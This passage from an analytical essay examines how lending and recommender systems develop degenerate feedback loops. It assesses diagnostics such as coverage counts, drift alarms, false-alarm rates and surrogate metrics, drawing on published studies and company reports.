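Coverage of the feature space is the counterpart of support. The team divides cases into groups with similar features and counts the recent outcomes in each. For the small lender, the count for self-employed applicants drops from 200 to zero in the second year. If the lender groups people only by age, it may not notice that the self-employed are missing, and if it uses hundreds of narrow groups, many will be empty by chance. The lender also can't tell from the counts whether the missing people would have repaid.

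Catalogue concentration is much less useful here. A lender has no fixed catalogue of applicants who should all get some exposure, and good decisions can be very uneven. A fraud model, for example, should concentrate its blocks on fraudulent payments. Police areas persist from one day to the next, as songs in a catalogue do, so a department could calculate a Gini coefficient for its patrols. But it would have to know the true crime rates to interpret the coefficient. In the Oakland example the correct split was 57% to 43%, so an even split would also have been wrong.

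Adding noise to live scores also works for these systems and can reveal performative drift in later cases. But it mostly randomises decisions close to the threshold, so it provides little information about people the model scores far below it.

### When a team can't randomise

Some randomisation is unacceptable. A court can't detain people by lottery to improve a model, and a bank can't release a random share of payments that sanctions law requires it to block. Even randomly approving loans can do harm, because a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than one who was refused.

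It is harder to judge whether to use a holdout set in medicine, where some patients would have to go without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it can be unethical not to use one, because without it all the other patients get less accurate scores. Their argument is about total harm, and the patients in the holdout set are worse off for the benefit of others. The researchers accept that if it is intolerable for even one patient to lack a score, a hospital has to use a worse model. They consider holdout sets easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay, where the stakes are low and standard practice works well.

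A team can limit randomisation to borderline cases, where it has little reason to prefer either decision. This would have helped the small lender, whose estimate for the self-employed was only one point below the cutoff. It wouldn't help a group that the model badly underrates.

Sometimes a team can uncover the outcome without changing the decision. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from those that never exist. A patient has a disease whether or not a doctor tests for it, so a hospital could offer the definitive test to a random sample of patients the model rates low-risk. A payment company could ask customers whether they made the payments it blocked. But a refused loan has no repayment to discover, so the lender could at best find out how the applicant repaid someone else.

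Differences between human decision-makers can also reveal some of the hidden outcomes. If one loan officer approves 90% of applicants and another approves 70% of a similar group, the first officer's records contain outcomes that the second officer's lack. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes earlier work that uses such differences to evaluate models. This source of information disappears if a single model with one threshold replaces all the officers.

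The same paper covers a case where neither randomisation nor further testing is possible. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient after a cardiac arrest, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered. The researchers use standard accuracy measures for patients with a known outcome and experts' judgements of the likely outcome for the rest, treating those judgements as imperfect guesses. Experts may also share the beliefs behind the original decisions, and then their agreement with the model would be weak evidence that it is right.

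Without any of these, a team can calculate the range of results consistent with its data. In the second year, the small lender knows that 768 employees repaid but not how many of the 200 people it refused would have, so between 76.8% and 96.8% of all applicants would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for a model's accuracy and fairness when decision-makers may have used information that isn't in the records. To get a single estimate, it assumes that cases with the same recorded features are alike whether or not their outcomes are known, and that every kind of case has a real chance of approval. The lender's model violates the second assumption because it never approves a self-employed applicant.

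## Whether early readings predict later harm

Some diagnostics can change long before clicks or profits do. A log's effective sample size falls on the day a model starts concentrating its choices, and a lender's approval rates change before the first loans come due. But these changes are useful warnings only if harm usually follows them and they rarely occur in healthy systems.

### What an early warning would need

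To rely on an alarm, a team needs to know its lead time (the time between the alarm and visible harm), its false-alarm rate (how often it goes off without a degenerate loop), and its miss rate (the share of degenerate loops that don't set it off). Lowering the alarm threshold gives more lead time and fewer misses, but more false alarms.

Lead time is hard to define when the harm never appears in the ordinary metrics, as in the two-song app's loop. The team would have to define harm by comparison, for example with an exploring arm that trains on its own data.

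Research on monitoring deployed models already describes alarms by their false-alarm rate and how quickly they detect real problems. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether a model's average error has risen too far above its normal level. It tries to detect real problems as quickly as possible while limiting the probability of a false alarm. *WATCH* (2025) compares methods at the same false-alarm rate, because any method can detect problems faster if it is allowed more false alarms. With the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, its monitors detected harmful changes more than three times as fast as methods that track the model's errors directly.

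In another comparison, *WATCH* allowed an average of one false alarm per 20,000 observations. At that rate, a music app with 10,000 requests a day would get a false alarm every two days on average if each request counted as an observation.

Methods for detecting harmful shifts look for a rise in the model's error. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes one that works before the true outcomes are known. But a degenerate loop can leave the measured error unchanged or reduce it, so a monitor that catches ordinary failures quickly might never detect the loop.

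### Checking at every retraining

Suppose the music app retrains every week, and each time the team tests whether exposure is more concentrated than in a fixed reference period, using the usual 5% significance level. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. With daily retraining and testing, the team should expect about 18 false alarms a year.

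The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.1% per test and makes each test less sensitive. If a test at 5% has an 80% chance of detecting a particular change in any one week, the stricter test has only a 31% chance. But if the change persists, the team gets another chance to detect it every week, so the correction mainly delays detection.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Average wait to detect the change |
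|---|---|---|
| Any week significant at 5% | 93% | 1.3 weeks |
| Two weeks in a row significant at 5% | 11% | 2.8 weeks |
| Any week significant at 0.1% | 5% | 3.2 weeks |

Giving up two weeks of lead time seems well worth it if the loop takes months to do damage. But the calculation is optimistic because real weekly readings are not independent. A Christmas season that concentrates listening for a month would trigger the two-week rule just as a loop would. The reference period also matters, because a team that compares each week only with the week before may never see a significant change, even if exposure narrows all year.

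Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms over 30 simulated daily checks of census data whose distribution never changed. One of the detectors was the population stability index, which sorts a feature's values into bins and compares the share in each bin, pᵢ, with the share in the reference data, qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

With the standard alarm threshold of 0.2, this index raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 records, on 12 days with 150 records, and on fewer than two with 200. Sampling noise can explain this. With ten bins and a large reference dataset, chance alone produces an average index of about 9/n for a batch of n records, or 0.18 for 50 records. Singh monitored 14 features, so at least one would almost always exceed 0.2. The Gini coefficient rises in quiet weeks for a similar reason.

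Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms for three other detectors, but the paper's detailed results show the same counts with and without it. The experiment covers ordinary drift in a single dataset. For feedback-loop diagnostics, the only reported false-alarm rates come from simulations, such as the 0–20% for CheckerBoard detection.

### Signals that predict return visits

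A surrogate is a short-term measurement that stands in for an outcome that takes months to observe. Research on surrogates directly tests whether early readings predict later ones.

Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, studied 2 million infrequent visitors to a Google recommendation platform with billions of users. Five months later, only 2.3% of them were visiting frequently. The researchers wanted to predict which ones would be, using measures from the first four weeks such as the variety of topics people consumed, how often they repeated items, and how long they took to return to different pages.

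The model had an AUC of 0.69, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen person who became a frequent visitor above a randomly chosen person who didn't 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among people who had consumed similar numbers of items at the start, the AUC was between 0.57 and 0.63, so much of the original predictive power seems to have come from how active people already were.

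An AUC of 0.69 is too low to reliably predict which people will become frequent visitors. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with the same spread, about 6% of the people in the top tenth of scores would become frequent visitors. That is well above 2.3%, but a prediction that everyone in the top tenth would become one would still be wrong for about 94% of them.

The most consistent predictors were the time between homepage visits and the entropy of the topics people consumed. The first is unsurprising because it already measures how often people return. The second is more relevant to feedback loops, but it depends on how one measures diversity. As people became frequent visitors, they explored more topics and also developed favourites, so the entropy of their topics rose while their consumption became less evenly spread over the topics they had tried. A team that monitored only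 evenness would have mistaken this for harmful narrowing.

Wang and colleagues then tested both signals in live experiments. In one, they multiplied the reward for a recommendation by e^(5Δ), where Δ is the change in a user's topic entropy, so an increase of 0.05 raised the reward by 28%. Users' enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visits were both higher than with the existing system, and the gains grew during the experiment. Rewarding quick returns to the homepage also increased visits, mainly among people who had visited rarely.

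These experiments suggest that the signals are useful targets for a recommender. They don't show that a fall in entropy predicts harm from a loop, because the study predicted which people would visit more, not which systems would get worse. The association between varied listening and retention at Spotify has the same limitation.

### Forecasting an experiment's long-term result

A surrogate index predicts each user's long-term outcome from several short-term measurements. Analysts compare the average prediction in each arm of an experiment to estimate the long-term effect without waiting for it. This works if the change being tested affects the long-term outcome only through those measurements, and if the relationship between the measurements and the outcome is the same as in the data used to build the index.

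Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, checked this approach on 200 A/B tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, using the first 14 days to predict the average effect over 63 days. Of the changes that the index would have led Netflix to launch, 79% showed a significant benefit over the full period and none was significantly harmful. The index identified 65% of all the changes that had a significant benefit.

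The paper also reports that the two methods reached the same conclusion in about 95% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. The index found no significant effect in about 86.5% of cases and the 63-day measurement in about 79%, so they can have agreed in at most about 92.5%. High agreement is also easy to achieve when most results are not significant, since always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right about 79% of the time. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, so part of the outcome was known in advance.

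When the assumptions fail, the error can be large and hard to notice. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, tested a surrogate index on an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The estimate was off by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the correct effect only 7.2% of the time. A diagnostic meant to catch such failures raised a warning in 11% of trials. The diagnostic did detect the problem in an advertising experiment with 14 million users. Some failures are big enough to ruin the estimate but too small to detect, a range Chen calls the "detection-damage gap". In simulations, larger samples moved this range towards smaller failures but didn't eliminate it.

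A feedback loop is likely to violate the assumptions needed to predict later harm from early readings, because much of its effect comes from future retraining. A greedy music app and one that explores may get similar clicks in their first two weeks, then diverge when a new song has an unlucky start. Those early clicks contain no information about how that song will do.

The long-term experiments used to check a surrogate may also fail to capture the feedback loop. If both arms trained on pooled data, as is usual, their 63-day results understate the effect of running each version alone. A surrogate could then predict those results perfectly and still fail to predict the harm.

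Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, avoid part of the problem by treating whole experiments as data points. They use 196 past experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company, and show that the usual surrogate assumptions fail there. To predict a new experiment's effect on day 55, their method finds past experiments with a similar pattern of daily effects over the first 20 days and fits a regression to how those turned out. A team could in principle predict whether a loop will do harm the same way, but it would need records of many earlier loops that had run long enough for any harm to appear.

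### When the early sign is wrong

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that a change rarely has opposite effects in the short and long run. They also said that the early effect on the metric of interest often predicts the long-run effect as well as a more elaborate index does. There are exceptions, though, and several involve the quality of the content a platform shows.

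| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality measures from its ranking | Activity higher after 1 month, with about 0.4% more impressions | Activity lower after 2 years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time 0.5% lower after 3 weeks | Watch time higher after 3 months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent lower at first | Time spent higher after a year |

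Relying on early engagement would have led to the wrong decision in all three cases. The cases don't show how much of the reversal came from retraining, because users may simply have got tired of clickbait or learned to trust their notifications. The effects may also have changed sign before the dates of the reported measurements.

Even when the early effect has the right sign, it may be much smaller than the later one. Participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If it approaches that size exponentially, a two-week test would capture about 30% of it. In an advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, some effects after a year were more than double those at two months.

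Reversals may seem rare partly because of which experiments companies continue. Sigerson and colleagues point out that teams usually stop obviously bad changes early, so there is less long-term evidence about harmful effects than beneficial ones. They also say there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) similarly found little or no published research on how long a change to a recommender takes to affect users' experience, or how long the effect lasts afterwards.

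A good surrogate can also stop predicting later outcomes once a team tries to improve it. One workshop participant gave the example of sending people a notification every seven days to raise seven-day engagement. Similarly, if managers set a target for the Gini coefficient, a measure of concentration, a team could meet it by placing obscure songs at the bottom of lists, where few people would see them.

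### What companies report

*Deep learning for recommender systems*, by Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, describes how Netflix limits its feedback loop. The company uses random exploration and also trains on videos that members found by searching, because people may search for things the recommender failed to show them. Using search data doesn't make anyone's recommendations worse, but Steck and colleagues say its effect on the loop is difficult to measure. Both methods are remedies, and neither detects when a loop is starting to do harm.

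In a Netflix patent application, *Implementing and Maintaining Feedback Loops in Recommendation Systems*, Tong, Qiao and colleagues (2024) propose a method for predicting how a feedback loop will deteriorate. The method identifies offline metrics that indicate harmful characteristics of the loop, trains a model on the relationship between those metrics, and reports the model's prediction to someone who can act on it.

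This model would give early warning if it worked, but neither a patent application nor a granted patent is evidence that its predictions are accurate. Justia's *Patents by Inventor Ding Tong* lists the filing as an application. The abstract doesn't name the metrics or give a lead time or an error rate. Netflix would need to train the model on examples of loops that deteriorated and loops that didn't, then test its predictions on loops that weren't in the training data.

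*Training Data Self-Poisoning*, an online essay, claims that the problem was common at Glovo, a delivery company. It says that Glovo's engineers audited more than 120 production models and found over half of them "outcome starved", meaning that feedback was collected almost exclusively on outcomes the models were already optimising for, without anyone noticing.

If the figure is right, missing feedback is a routine problem that can go unnoticed in most of a company's models. But the figure is second-hand, and the essay leaves out how the engineers classified the models, how long the problem had lasted, and how many models were making worse decisions as a result. A model that is missing feedback may still choose well, as the two-song app would if A really were the better song. Without these details, the audit gives no basis for estimating lead time or a miss rate.

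### Offline gains that fail to appear online

*Training Data Self-Poisoning* also says that a gap between offline and online results is often the first measurable sign of a loop, and that by then the loop has been running for months. The essay gives no data for either claim, but Netflix's experience helps in judging them.

When Netflix began using deep learning, some new models did much better than older ones on historical data. Steck and colleagues report that these gains sometimes disappeared in A/B tests, and in rare cases the new model did worse. They suggest that offline tests measure short-term signals such as plays, while Netflix wants long-term satisfaction, and that a more powerful model can be better at optimizing for the wrong goal. The training data may also differ from the situations where the model will be used, partly because the feedback loop can amplify biases in the log.

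A gap is weak evidence of a degenerate loop because it can appear in a company's first A/B test of a new model, before that model has influenced any training data, although earlier models may have shaped the log. In the RecLab simulations, where the starting data had no exposure bias, offline accuracy predicted the ratings users later gave. This result suggests that a distorted log could be one cause of the gap, but it doesn't show how much of Netflix's gap came from the loop.

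Teams can also miss the gap when there is a loop. In the two-song app, a model that played B would do better online, but the old trial data make it look worse offline. Teams usually run A/B tests only on models that do well offline, so they would probably never test this one live and never measure the gap.

A team could instead track how well offline gains predict online gains over many releases. If the correlation fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the team would need about 110 releases before the fall and 110 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. With 20 in each period, the difference would usually look like noise.

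The gap is a late sign of narrowing, because it appears only after the log is distorted and someone has built and tested a model that exposes the distortion. It can still appear early enough to prevent some harm, since an A/B test can stop a bad model before it reaches most users. Comparing predictions with outcomes on exploration traffic is faster because it doesn't require a new model.

### Testing several diagnostics on one loop

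No published study seems to have compared when several of these diagnostics raise an alarm on the same known loop. Such a study could use a company's old records if they included logs from many rounds of retraining, with the candidates, propensities and model versions, and some exploration traffic from throughout the period.

A test of whether early readings predict later harm would need independent evidence that the loop did harm, and roughly when. The best source would be an experiment in which greedy and exploring arms each trained on their own data. The researchers would set every alarm threshold in advance and calculate each reading using only the data available on that date. Otherwise they could choose thresholds that give an early alarm only in the case they studied.

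The exploration experiment by Su and colleagues had several of these elements, including separate logs and a growing difference in user satisfaction. Weekly figures for exposure concentration, effective sample size and errors on exploration traffic might show which measure changed first, and how long before the difference in satisfaction each one changed.

Studying one loop would give a single lead time for each diagnostic, but would not show how often the diagnostic misses loops. Even if an alarm caught nine of ten known loops, a 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. Measuring false alarms requires systems without a harmful loop, including some with growing catalogues, seasonal hits and newly launched models. If an alarm did not go off in any of 50 such systems, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%.

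Simulations could provide these numbers more cheaply. Researchers could run hundreds of artificial platforms, some with harmful loops and some without, and record every alarm. The resulting lead times would depend on how the simulated users were assumed to behave, but a diagnostic that gave late or unreliable warnings under every plausible assumption would be a poor candidate for use on a real platform.
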